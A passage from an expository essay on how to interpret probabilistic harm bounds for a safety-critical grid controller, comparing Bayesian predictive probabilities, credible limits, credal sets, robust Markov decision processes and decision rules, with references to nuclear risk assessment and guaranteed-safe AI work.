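where λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets how slowly one learns from experience. Say each year brings no blackout, a minor one or a major one, and a controller has run for 1,000 years with none at all. With λ = 3, the probability of a major blackout next year is about 1 in 1,000. With λ = 0.3, it is about 1 in 10,000. Carnap's formula doesn't say which λ to use, and critics have objected that any choice is arbitrary.

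A formal proof doesn't settle the matter either. A verifier can prove that 5.1 in 10 million follows from the theories, the prior and the data. It could prove just as well that an engineer who gives the shared fault a prior of one in a billion should expect harm with a probability of about 1 in 100 million. Her beliefs are coherent, so nobody could make a Dutch book against her. But if engineers have found shared faults in similar equipment before, her prior is foolish, and the proof doesn't correct it. The bounds that Bengio and colleagues derive depend on the true theory having a prior weight above zero, which a proof inside the model can't establish.

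The number is therefore best read as the credence that anyone who accepts this prior and these likelihoods should have. It becomes the regulator's own probability when she has examined the prior and is willing to defend it.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear engineers faced the same question decades ago. As Aven and Zio (2011) recount, nuclear power plants were the first large technological systems to undergo probabilistic risk assessment. The best-known early assessment, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, worked out how failures of individual parts could combine into a serious accident, because there was no long record of meltdowns from which to estimate their probability.

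George Apostolakis defended the degree-of-belief reading of such figures in *Science* in 1990. He argued that safety assessments need expert opinion because they deal with rare events, and that the subjective theory of probability is the right framework for combining that opinion with experiments and operating statistics. He separated the uncertainty inside a physical model (the harm rates in the grid example) from the analysts' uncertainty about the model's parameters and assumptions (the weights).

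In 1978, a review group appointed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said it couldn't tell whether the 1975 study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it thought the study had greatly understated its error bounds. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Calling the figures degrees of belief doesn't answer the group's criticism, because experts' beliefs can be coherent and still overconfident.

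A second difficulty is lack of experience. *Probabilistic Uncertainty and Technological Risks* points out that new technologies have no established period of safe operation and that many of their risks are unknown. Risk assessments then have to rely more on expert opinion, while the experts have less evidence to base it on. Aven and Zio discuss alternatives that don't rely on probability alone, including possibility theory, which is formally a special case of imprecise probability.

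*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) presents risk assessment as a complement to traditional safety methods and calls peer review an essential part of it. In review, the experts have to defend their judgements to people who might have judged differently, though the resulting probability is still a degree of belief and not a frequency. A developer who certifies its own controller with its own prior has not had to defend its judgements in this way.

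### An unknown rate without chances

Engineers who accept all this will still talk about "the unknown blackout rate", as though the grid had a chance of failing that they were trying to discover. De Finetti thought there was no such chance. He wrote "Probability does not exist" in the 1974 preface to his *Theory of Probability*. In a passage that *Probability Does Not Exist (Part IV)* reproduces, he complains that attempts to give probability a "nobler" status have only caused confusion. He therefore had to explain why talk of unknown rates works so well.

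His explanation relies on a property called *exchangeability*. A series of years is exchangeable for an engineer if her probability for any pattern of blackouts depends only on how many there are, not on when they occur. One blackout in ten years is then equally probable in the first year and in the seventh. De Finetti proved that if she would say this of a series of any length, her beliefs have the same form as those of someone who thinks there is a fixed but unknown rate p and spreads credence over its possible values. For any particular pattern with k blackouts in n years, her probability is the average of

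pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over those values of p, weighted by the credence in each. She can use the mathematics of unknown rates without believing that the grid has one. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits exchangeability with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief.

Suppose that, under each theory in the grid example, one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. The engineers' beliefs are then exchangeable, with p equal to either 1 in 100 million or 1 in 1,000. If a blackout happens next year, Bayes' rule raises the weight of Theory B from 0.0005 to about 0.98. The probability of another blackout the year after then rises to nearly 1 in 1,000, about 1,900 times what it was before, even though the blackout didn't change the equipment.

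This also affects the probability of a blackout across a fleet. If each system-year had a known, independent 5.1 in 10 million chance of a blackout, the probability of at least one in 30,000 system-years would be about 1.5 per cent. The engineers' probability is only about 0.08 per cent, because blackouts would cluster if the shared fault exists and would almost certainly not happen if it doesn't. A regulator who sees only the yearly figure can't tell which case applies.

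Exchangeability is itself a judgement, and it often fails. Relays wear out and attackers learn which tricks work, so a blackout in the twentieth year may be more probable than one in the first. If the developer updates the controller after year five, the engineers have no reason to treat years four and six as interchangeable. De Finetti had a weaker condition, *partial exchangeability*, under which the years of each version are exchangeable among themselves. The theorem doesn't determine how much the old version's record should count for the new one, so the engineers have to judge that themselves.

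Critics can also ask why anyone would regard the years as exchangeable. The natural answer is that the grid, the controller and the safeguards stay the same in the relevant ways, but believing that sounds much like believing in a stable propensity. De Finetti could reply that it is only a belief about which differences matter. Either way, the engineers have to inspect the equipment to find out whether it has changed.

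## Averaged harm probability or an upper limit on an unknown harm rate

Two engineers who agree about the theories, the weights and the evidence can still give the regulator different numbers. One reports the predictive harm probability of 5.1 in 10 million. The other treats the harm rate as an unknown quantity and reports a *credible upper limit*, a value that the rate doesn't exceed with a stated posterior probability. At a level of 1 − δ, the limit is the smallest u for which

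P(harm rate ≤ u | data) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the probability of error that the engineer will accept. A *confidence limit* looks similar, but its percentage describes how often a statistical method succeeds, not the probability of a value of the rate.

At a level of 99.9 per cent, the limit is Theory A's harm rate, because Theory A's posterior weight of 0.9995 exceeds that level. At 99.99 per cent, the weight is too small, so the limit has to cover Theory B as well.

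| What the engineer reports | Harm per year | Compared with the regulator's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% credible upper limit | 1 in 100 million | One hundredth of it |
| Predictive harm probability | 5.1 in 10 million | About half of it |
| 99.99% credible upper limit | 1 in 1,000 | A thousand times higher |

The two credible limits differ by a factor of 100,000 on the same evidence. The limit stays at 1 in 100 million until the credible level passes 99.95 per cent, then jumps to 1 in 1,000 because the model contains no theory with a harm rate between those of A and B. With more theories the limit would rise more gradually, but the rise could still be steep if a little posterior weight lay on much higher rates.

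A developer who can choose the confidence level can therefore choose whether the controller passes. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, complained that safety standards gave little guidance on what level to require. IEC 61508, for example, linked its grades of safety to probabilities of failure but didn't specify how confident an assessor should be that a system achieved them.

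### Probability of frequency

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) propose reporting the whole distribution. They use "frequency" only for the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. They give probabilities a scale by comparing them with drawing a numbered coupon from a basket. On this scale, a weight of 0.0005 on Theory B means the engineers are as confident in Theory B as they would be of drawing one particular coupon from a basket of 2,000.

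Someone with a coin can ask how probable heads is on the next toss, or what percentage of 10,000 tosses will land heads. The answer to the second question is a curve that gives a probability to each possible percentage, which Kaplan and Garrick call a *probability of frequency*. The curve's average is the probability of heads on the next toss, but the average isn't enough to work out the curve. In the grid example, the curve has two spikes, one at each theory's harm rate. Those two spikes are enough to calculate the predictive harm probability and every credible limit.

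The format also answers a question people always ask about risk figures, which is how confident the analysts are in them. This question makes sense even when the figure is itself a degree of confidence, because the analysts can imagine operating the plant for millions of years and ask how sure they are of the accident frequency they would find. Kaplan and Garrick draw a family of curves showing the frequency of accidents of different sizes, with one curve for each level of confidence. For instance, the analysts are 90 per cent confident that the true frequencies are no higher than those on the 90 per cent curve.

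They add a category for accidents that nobody has thought of and give it its own probability curve, based on the evidence that no such accident has happened yet. Engineers who had overlooked Theory B could have allowed for it this way, though they would have had little evidence to guide their choice of curve.

Kaplan and Garrick thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk. They accepted that analysts could reduce the curves to one number, but warned that this loses a great deal of information. A regulator with a numerical limit still has to reduce them in some such way, because it must either license the controller or refuse.

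### From a limit to an average and back

The British nuclear industry once came close to treating a credible limit as the probability of failure. In the early 1990s, the emergency shutdown software for the Sizewell B reactor was allowed at most 1 failure per 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence showed it met this target. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, and the regulators accepted the software on that basis. According to Bishop and colleagues, the reasoning at one stage seemed to be that people were reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000, so they could claim only 1 in 1,000 and treat that as the true figure.

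Bishop and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Suppose an engineer will say only that the rate is at most u with probability 1 − δ. To find the highest average compatible with that statement, move all the probability to the highest rates it allows. A share of 1 − δ goes to u itself. The remaining δ goes to a rate of 1, at which harm is certain. The average is then

(1 − δ) × u + δ × 1 = u + δ − uδ

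To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure for the failure probability of Sizewell B's software, an expert would have needed 99.91 per cent confidence that the true probability was 1 in 10,000 or lower.

The result is worse for the grid controller. If its 95 per cent credible limit is one in a million, the formula gives 0.05 + 0.000001 − 0.00000005, or about 1 in 20, which is 50,000 times the regulator's limit. Lowering u barely helps, because nearly all of the total comes from δ. To certify an average of one in a million from a credible limit alone, the engineer would need a doubt of less than one in a million, which few engineers could honestly claim. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as reminders that even thorough safety assessments can be wrong.

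An engineer may be able to rule out very high rates, since nobody expects even a bad controller to cause a blackout every year. If she can rule out any rate above 1 in 1,000, the same 95 per cent limit caps the average at about 5 in 100,000, which is much lower but still about 50 times too high. Evidence of harmless operation also lowers the cap, since a controller that has run for a year without a blackout can't be one that fails every year.

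Deriving a limit from an average is easier. By Markov's inequality, if the predictive harm probability is p, the probability that the harm rate is p/δ or more is at most δ. If it were higher, those rates alone would contribute more than δ × p/δ = p to the average. A predictive harm probability of one in a million therefore guarantees a 95 per cent credible limit of at most 20 in a million. In the grid example, the inequality limits the probability of a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more to at most 0.00051. The actual probability is 0.0005, so the example puts almost as much probability on such rates as a distribution with this average can.

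The two summaries can also rank controllers in opposite orders. Suppose a rival controller has a known harm rate of 1 in 10 million. Its 99.9 per cent limit is ten times the original controller's, but its predictive harm probability is a fifth of the original's. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn that assessors who want to be cautious can end up too optimistic, because what counts as conservative depends on the measure.

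### One copy or a thousand

The case for the average is stronger when there is one controller on one grid. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) imagines a number that would settle the probability of an event for anyone who knew it, much as the harm rate would for a blackout. He shows that someone who doesn't know the number has to use the mean of its distribution, not the median, which people had sometimes suggested. In the grid example, the median is 1 in 100 million, which leaves out Theory B. Howard adds that any decision made without further information must also use the mean. The expected loss from a £2 billion blackout, about £1,000, would therefore be the same if the engineers knew that the harm rate was 5.1 in 10 million.

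The two situations differ if the regulator can order an inspection before she decides. If engineers found and removed the shared fault, the expected loss would fall to only £20 a year. If the rate were known to be 5.1 in 10 million, there would be no such fault to find. The regulator can work out from the average how much harm to expect if she licenses the controller today, but not whether an inspection would be worth the money.

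The case for a limit is stronger when many copies share the same unknown rate. Suppose the developer installs 1,000 copies. If each grid has an unrelated risk of 5.1 in 10 million, the probability of two or more blackouts in a year is about 1 in 7.7 million. But if all the copies have the same safeguards, either Theory A is true of all of them or Theory B is. The probability of two or more blackouts is then about 1 in 7,600, although the expected number of blackouts is the same. Over thirty years without repairs, the probability of twenty or more blackouts is about 1 in 2,000 if the copies share a fault and practically zero if their risks are unrelated.

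The regulator can see this from the 99.99 per cent limit of 1 in 1,000, but not from the 99.9 per cent limit, which is more reassuring than the average. A credible limit reveals a small chance of a large rate only if δ is smaller than that chance, and the regulator may not know how small that chance is when she chooses the level.

A Bayesian can reply that the regulator should average the outcome she is worried about. For two particular copies that both cause a blackout next year, she needs the average of the rate squared:

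0.0005 × (1/1,000)² + 0.9995 × (1/100,000,000)² ≈ 5 in 10 billion

Squaring the average rate gives a figure about 1,900 times too low. Howard notes that, in general, the probability of a given number of events in n exchangeable trials depends on the first n *moments* of the distribution, which are the averages of the rate, its square, its cube and so on. This reply seems right to me, but it requires the developer to supply the whole distribution or calculate the fleet's risk directly.

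A regulator who considers twenty blackouts exactly twenty times as bad as one can still use the simple average. She could also plan to shut down the whole fleet after its first blackout, which would limit the damage if Theory B is true. That plan fails if the blackouts happen at once, for example because one heatwave triggers the fault on many grids.

### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

A credible limit only makes sense if the engineers separate the *aleatory* uncertainty within each theory from the *epistemic* uncertainty about which theory is true. The predictive harm probability combines the two.

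Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, argue that engineers should keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate, because mixing them can bias an analysis and lead people to misread the results. In their example, a structure's strength averages 50 units and its load averages 20, and both vary randomly. With the amounts of variation they assume, the probability of failure is about 2.7 in 1,000. But the engineers have only estimated the averages, and if the true average strength is 45, the same formula gives about 10 in 1,000. Li and colleagues would therefore report an interval of failure probabilities or a distribution over them. They allow a single averaged figure when there are enough data to make the remaining epistemic uncertainty small.

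People disagree about whether the line between the two kinds of uncertainty is a fact about the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives radioactive decay as an example of randomness that physical law makes irreducible. By contrast, Bishop and colleagues explain that a program that has failed in certain circumstances will fail again whenever exactly those circumstances recur. A common view now is that the uncertainty about software failure lies in which circumstances will cause it and when they will arise, though some software experts used to conclude that probabilities of failure were meaningless because programs behave this way. For a grid controller, the circumstances depend on things like demand and the weather, so a better forecast could let engineers predict some of what had seemed random.

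In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise, so the distinction depends on the modeller. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) similarly calls the distinction a decision about where to stop refining the model.

This choice can change a credible limit without changing the average. Suppose another team of engineers treats the shared fault as a chance event that appears in any given copy in any given year with probability 0.0005. Their model has only one theory, with a harm rate of 5.1 in 10 million, so their credible limit is 5.1 in 10 million at every level. Both teams assign the same probability to a blackout next year, but the second team's 99.99 per cent limit is about 2,000 times lower.

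That is a serious weakness in credible limits, but the new team also made a mistake. Their model draws the fault independently for every copy and every year, but the copies share one design, which either has the fault or doesn't. If one controller caused a blackout, their estimate of the risk from the other 999 would not rise. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) describes a related problem in nested simulations, where the way analysts classify and separate uncertainties can mislead readers about the upper and lower bounds on a probability.

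If an uncertainty would turn out the same way for every copy, the engineers therefore have to put it in the weights, not in the harm rate. They can check this for the shared fault by asking whether inspecting one controller's safeguards would tell them about all thousand.

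## Reading the bound as the worst case over a set of probabilities

The engineers put a weight of 0.0005 on the shared fault, but other competent assessors would accept any weight from 0.0001 to 0.01. If the regulator adopts 0.0005, she treats it as the only weight the evidence supports. She could instead keep the whole range and license the controller only if the probability of harm is low enough at every weight in it.

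The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley both held that a rational person's beliefs can take the form of a set of distributions. Walley developed the idea in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Levi used the term "credal set" to mean a closed convex set of distributions. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The mixtures don't affect the worst case, because the average of two probabilities can't exceed the higher one.

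The case for using a set of probabilities starts from the difference between balanced evidence and hardly any evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads may report a 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss, and so may someone who has just picked up a badly bent coin. But the second person has no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.4, so by naming a single number she claims knowledge she doesn't have. The regulator is in a similar position when judging whether new equipment has a hidden fault. Averaging the assessors' weights doesn't solve this problem, because the test results don't determine how much each assessor should count.

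### Buying prices and selling prices

The counterpart of the upper probability is the *lower probability*, the lowest that any distribution in the credal set gives an event. In the grid example, the probability of harm rises steadily with the weight on Theory B, so only the two extreme weights matter:

0.0001 × 1/1,000 + 0.9999 × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1.1 in 10 million

0.01 × 1/1,000 + 0.99 × 1/100,000,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

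The upper probability is ten times the regulator's limit, so the controller fails.

The controller would also fail if we averaged over the range instead of taking the worst case. The average is about 5 in a million if the weight is uniformly distributed, and about 2 in a million if its logarithm is. The worst-case reading is therefore between two and five times as strict as averaging in this case.

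Walley interpreted lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. He allowed a person to have different prices for buying and selling a bet, where de Finetti had required a single price at which she would take either side. The lower probability gives the most she would pay for a ticket, and the upper probability gives the least she would accept to sell one. For a ticket that pays £1 million if the controller causes a blackout next year, an assessor with the whole range of weights would pay up to 11p and would sell for £10 or more. At any price in between, she would do neither. On this reading, a harm bound gives the lowest premium at which a cautious assessor would insure the grid.

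Her prices don't expose her to a Dutch book. The upper probability of the shared fault is 0.01 and the upper probability of its absence is 0.9999, which add up to 1.0099. Someone who bought £1 tickets on both at those prices would be sure to lose money, but she only sells at them, so she would collect £1.0099 and pay out £1. In general, nobody can guarantee her a loss as long as at least one probability distribution gives every event a probability between her buying and selling prices for a £1 ticket on it.

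### Intervals inside a Markov model

Sets of probabilities can also describe the equipment itself. Engineers often model a grid by how it moves between states, and in a *Markov model* the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. Suppose that in any month a working grid develops a serious fault with probability between 1 and 3 in 100,000. An attempt to recover from the fault fails with probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a failed recovery means a blackout. Over twelve months, the lowest and highest probabilities of a blackout are approximately

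12 × 1/100,000 × 1/1,000 = 1.2 in 10 million

12 × 3/100,000 × 1/100 = 3.6 in a million

The controller fails again, this time by a factor of 3.6.

Real controllers also choose actions, which a Markov decision process adds to a Markov model. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model as a game in which the controller picks actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks the probabilities in the set that are worst for the controller.

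The usual method for solving the game is *robust value iteration*, which builds up the worst case one step at a time. Let hₙ be the highest probability of a blackout within n months, starting from a working grid. Then h₀ = 0, and

hₙ₊₁ = max [ a × (b + (1 − b) × hₙ) + (1 − a) × hₙ ]

where a is the monthly fault probability, b is the probability that recovery fails, and nature chooses both from their intervals. This gives 3 in 10 million after one month and 3.6 in a million after twelve. With several actions available, the controller would compute this maximum for each action and take the action with the smallest.

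A state may have hundreds of possible successors, each with its own probability interval. Suilen and colleagues give a quick procedure for finding the worst-case probabilities. It starts every successor at its lowest permitted probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst successors first, raising each to its upper limit until the total reaches 1. Verification programs such as PRISM and Storm include methods of this kind, so developers could already compute worst cases for interval models, though they would still have to justify the intervals.

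### When every parameter is worst at once

The figure of 3.6 in a million combines the most frequent faults with the least reliable recovery, and that combination may be impossible. Suppose the maintenance crew has time either to work on preventing faults or to practise recovering from them, but not both. If it works on prevention, the probability of a fault is 1 in 100,000 a month, but recovery fails 1 time in 100. If it practises recovery, the probability of a fault is 3 in 100,000 a month, and recovery fails 1 time in 1,000. The yearly probability of a blackout is then 1.2 in a million in the first case and 0.36 in a million in the second. The interval calculation gives three times the larger of these.

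The interval calculation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that the probabilities in one state can take any of their permitted values, whatever the probabilities in the other states are. The name comes from the rectangle, where any permitted width goes with any permitted height. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) suggests checking this assumption by looking for a parameter that affects the transitions out of two different states. Here, the crew's use of its time affects the transitions out of both the working state and the faulty one. A shared parameter doesn't always make the interval calculation too pessimistic, though. If a smaller maintenance budget makes faults more frequent and recovery less reliable, the worst values occur together, and 3.6 in a million is right.

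Engineers accept rectangularity mainly because it makes the computation feasible. Grand-Clément proves that without it, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. The proof takes a problem already known to be hard, deciding whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once, and restates it as a problem of finding a worst case. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that rectangular sets are, in general, the only ones for which a step-by-step calculation like robust value iteration works.

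Replacing a set with a larger rectangular one can raise the upper probability but can't lower it. The certificate is still sound, but the regulator may refuse a controller because of a combination of circumstances that can't arise.

Sets chosen for ease of computation can also hide how much a controller gains by learning. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the controller doesn't know which is which. A controller without a memory can do no better than choose at random every time, and it reaches the good state half the time. One with a memory chooses at random once, sees where the action led, and is right from then on. But the fast methods generally need convex sets, so engineers might add all the transition probabilities in between. Nature can then make each action lead to the good state half the time, so remembering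 past outcomes no longer helps. The enlarged set allows a fixed but unknown fact to be treated as a new chance event at every step. The engineers who modelled the shared fault as a separate chance event in every copy and every year made the same substitution.

### The share of probability that may go anywhere

Intervals around known parameters don't cover what the engineers left out. Suppose they trust their model except for a share ε of the probability, about which they assume nothing. Every distribution they admit has the form

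(1 − ε) × P + ε × Q

where P is the model's distribution and Q can be any distribution at all. Statisticians call this *ε-contamination*. If the model gives harm a probability p, the probability of harm is (1 − ε) × p + ε × Q(harm). Q(harm) can't be more than 1, and it equals 1 for a Q under which harm is certain. The upper probability is therefore exactly

(1 − ε) × p + ε

The first term can't be negative, so the upper probability is never below ε, however small p is.

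With the engineers' p of 5.1 in 10 million, ε has to stay below about 4.9 in 10 million for the controller to pass. Even if a verifier proved that p was zero, ε, the engineers' doubt about their model, could be no more than one in a million. Bishop and colleagues used the same arithmetic to turn a confidence level into an average, but their doubt was about the failure rate rather than the model. If p is zero and nature may redirect a share ε of the probability at each of n steps, the upper probability of harm is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is one minus the guaranteed probability of success in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an imperfect world model.

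A developer can certify an upper probability below ε only by limiting the probability of harm in the doubtful share. If that probability is at most r, the upper probability falls to (1 − ε) × p + ε × r. The grid example already relies on such a limit. The most pessimistic assessor gives a weight of 0.01 to Theory B, under which a blackout happens once in a thousand years. If that 0.01 instead covered anything that might be wrong with the model, with no limit on harm, the upper probability would be about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000. A developer might justify r with an independent relay that disconnects the controller when it misbehaves. But engineers can be wrong about the relay too, so its analysis needs its own ε.

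A Bayesian who reserves the same ε for unforeseen problems gets a lower number than the worst case only because she chooses a value for r, and she may have no better evidence about r than someone who assumes the worst. This weakens the objection that worst-case reasoning is useless for limits as low as one in a million.

### People, attackers and infra-Bayesianism

Dalrymple and colleagues model people with *nondeterminism*, which means listing their possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. For example, an operator who hears an alarm might reset the system, call a supervisor or ignore the alarm. If the yearly probability of a blackout is 2 in 10 million after a reset, 4 in 10 million after a call and 30 in 10 million when the alarm is ignored, the verifier has to report 30 in 10 million, even if hardly anyone ignores alarms.

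Evidence about people can tighten the bound without a full theory of their behaviour. If records show that operators ignore at most one alarm in ten, the worst permitted mixture gives

0.1 × 3/1,000,000 + 0.9 × 4/10,000,000 = 6.6 in 10 million

and the controller passes. The developer has to show that the records still apply, because operators who come to trust the controller may start to ignore more alarms.

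The worst case also depends on what an adversary knows when acting. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two safeguards is on duty, and a saboteur can disable one. She disables the one on duty half the time if she has to choose before the toss, and every time if she can wait for the result. Suilen and colleagues describe a similar effect in a robust decision process. The worst-case probabilities reduce the controller's expected reward to 55 if they can depend on each action the controller takes, but only to 75 if they can't. An attacker can respond to what the controller has just done, whereas a relay's failure rate doesn't. A model that leaves out this difference can give a bound that is too low for attackers or needlessly high for relays.

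In the founding thesis for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple asks that the framework combining Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty also cover processes that may never finish. Dalrymple lists it as an inconvenience that the result in the known candidates depends on the order of random events and free choices, as it does for the saboteur. Dalrymple also notes that researchers had reached nearly the same structure from two directions, one motivated entirely by AI safety.

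Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing their AI safety work on *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020. It addresses a weakness in Bayesian learning, whose usual guarantees assume that one of the learner's theories is true. A controller can hardly have a complete theory of the world it is part of, which also contains people and perhaps other AI systems as complicated as itself. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify the relays' failure rate and assume nothing about what the operators do. The hypothesis is then a credal set containing every probability distribution with that failure rate. The learner considers many such hypotheses and judges its options by their worst cases. If one hypothesis is right about what it specifies, the learner should eventually do nearly as well as is possible in that hypothesis's worst case, whatever the operators do.

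Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved results of this kind for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the outcome. She replaced the probability distribution behind each problem with a credal set and bounded the learner's *regret*, meaning how far it falls short of the worst-case value it could have guaranteed had it known the right set. She left open when such algorithms can run efficiently and how to extend them to longer sequences of decisions. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* addresses efficiency. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage for infra-Bayesian agents in reinforcement learning, where actions affect later situations.

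This is an improvement for a world model that will inevitably be incomplete, since the truth only has to fit one of the partial descriptions. But a bound on regret is very different from a bound on harm. One of Kosoy's bounds grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Leaving other factors aside, that allows losses equivalent to about 1,000 bad rounds in a million, which is too many for a grid controller that has a limit of one in a million and so can't rely on blackouts to learn.

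### Who chooses the set

An upper probability depends entirely on the most extreme distribution in the set. If the assessor who gives Theory B a weight of 0.01 retires, and the next most pessimistic colleague gives it 0.0009, the upper probability drops from 1 in 100,000 to about 9 in 10 million and the controller passes, even though nobody has learned anything about the safeguards. A developer therefore has a reason to keep pessimists off the panel, and a rival has a reason to add one. Somebody still has to decide which priors are reasonable, just as they would have to choose the prior in a Bayesian calculation. The advantage of a set is that adding a doubtful prior cannot make the bound less cautious.

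If the set of probabilities is too wide, the bound can't help a regulator choose between options. A *vacuous* set contains every distribution, so the upper probability of any possible harm is 1. A blackout therefore has an upper probability of 1 under both the new controller and the old one, and a regulator who rejected every option with a high upper probability would also have to reject keeping the old controller.

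Computing a separate interval for each system can also hide an obvious improvement. Suppose blackouts happen only in extreme heatwaves, whose yearly probability is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. In a heatwave, the old system fails with probability 1 in 1,000 and the new controller with probability 1 in 2,000. The yearly probability of a blackout is then between 1 and 10 in a million for the old system, and between 0.5 and 5 in a million for the new controller. The intervals overlap and both upper probabilities exceed the limit, but the new controller halves the risk whatever the probability of a heatwave. The regulator can see this only by comparing the two systems at the same heatwave probability. The example specification in Dalrymple's thesis makes its comparison with doing nothing in this way, with the unknowns resolved identically in both cases.

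### Decision rules for credal sets

The best-known rule for choosing with a credal set is *maxmin expected utility*. The chooser finds the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives each option, then takes the option for which this is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if by this rule. The distinctive condition is a taste for hedging, which means that someone who finds two gambles equally attractive likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

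Dalrymple's thesis instead cites minimax weighted expected regret, a rule that Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung proposed in 2012. An option's regret under a distribution is how far its expected utility falls short of the best option's. Each distribution has a weight between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most credible. The rule picks the option whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

The two rules can give different results for the grid. Suppose the controller would save £12,000 a year, a blackout would cost £2 billion, and the old system never causes one. For simplicity, we consider only the most optimistic and the most pessimistic assessors and give both a weight of 1.

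| Option | Expected gain if B has weight 0.0001 | Expected gain if B has weight 0.01 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | £11,780 | −£8,020 | £8,020 |
| Refuse | £0 | £0 | £11,780 |

Under maxmin, the regulator refuses the licence, because refusing can't lose money and licensing might. If she minimises her largest regret instead, she grants it, because she could forgo more by refusing than she could lose by licensing. If the optimist's weight falls to 0.5, the largest regret from refusing drops to £5,890, and she refuses under the regret rule too. Halpern and Leung's rule thus lets her discount an implausible assessor without removing him, but she needs to defend the discount.

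Regret also depends on which options are available. With both weights back at 1, suppose the regulator could also strengthen the old system, which would gain £10,000 if the pessimist is right and lose £5,000 if the optimist is. The largest regrets become £18,020 for licensing, £11,780 for refusing and £16,780 for strengthening, so the regulator now refuses the controller because of an option she doesn't take. This is awkward for a licensing rule, since companies could change the decision by submitting proposals they don't expect to be accepted.

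In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued against credal sets in general. He imagined two bets about the same claim. A bet against it wins $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true. A bet on it wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. For someone whose probabilities for the claim run from 0.1 to 0.8, the worst-case expected loss is $5 on the bet against it and $7.50 on the bet on it. If she judges each bet by its own worst case, she rejects both and misses the guaranteed $5. Anyone with a single probability accepts at least one, since the bet against the claim is favourable below 0.6 and the bet on it is favourable above 0.4. Elga found each way he considered for someone with a credal set to avoid this mistake implausible, so he concluded that rational people have single probabilities.

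Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied in *Should Subjective Probabilities be Sharp?* (2014) that Elga demands too much of people who make choices in sequence. A maxmin chooser who knows that both bets are coming can see that if she takes the bet against the claim, adding the bet on it will guarantee her $5, which beats refusing both. This reply implies that a bet's appeal depends on which bets she already holds. That still seems acceptable, since people buy insurance because of the risks they already face.

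Elga's example still shows a risk for regulators, who often judge applications one at a time. If one backup system works only in hot weather and another only in cold, each may fail a worst-case test by itself, even though the two together would keep the power on all year.

### Worst credence or worst chance

Each interval in the Markov model is a range of possible values for a chance. If the true monthly fault probability and the true probability of a failed recovery lie within their intervals, the chance of a blackout next year is at most 3.6 in a million.

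The credal set in the grid example contains degrees of belief, so its upper probability, 1 in 100,000, is the highest probability of harm that any assessor on the panel assigns. It doesn't limit the true harm rate, which is either 1 in 100 million or 1 in 1,000. Both rates fall outside the panel's range of 1.1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, and if Theory B is true, the rate of blackouts caused by the controller is a hundred times the upper probability. A regulator who wants a ceiling on the harm rate itself has to use the rate under the worst theory, 1 in 1,000, even though every assessor thinks that theory improbable.

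The worst-case bound is guaranteed to hold only if the true probabilities lie within the set. If the true chance of a fault is 1 in 10,000 each month and recovery fails 1 time in 100, the yearly probability of harm is about 12 in a million, more than three times the computed bound.

Grand-Clément shows that when engineers estimate the set from data, the worst-case guarantee holds with at least the probability that the estimated set contains the true model. If the estimation method captures the true model in 95 per cent of uses, the guarantee holds in at least 95 per cent of them. Engineers can raise that share by widening the set, but a wider set usually has a higher upper probability.

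## Reading the bound as a claim with a known error rate

An engineer can use a method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time without knowing the true harm rate or choosing a prior. She applies a formula to the controller's operating record and gets a *confidence limit*, U. The formula has to satisfy

P(U ≥ p) ≥ 1 − δ for every possible harm rate p

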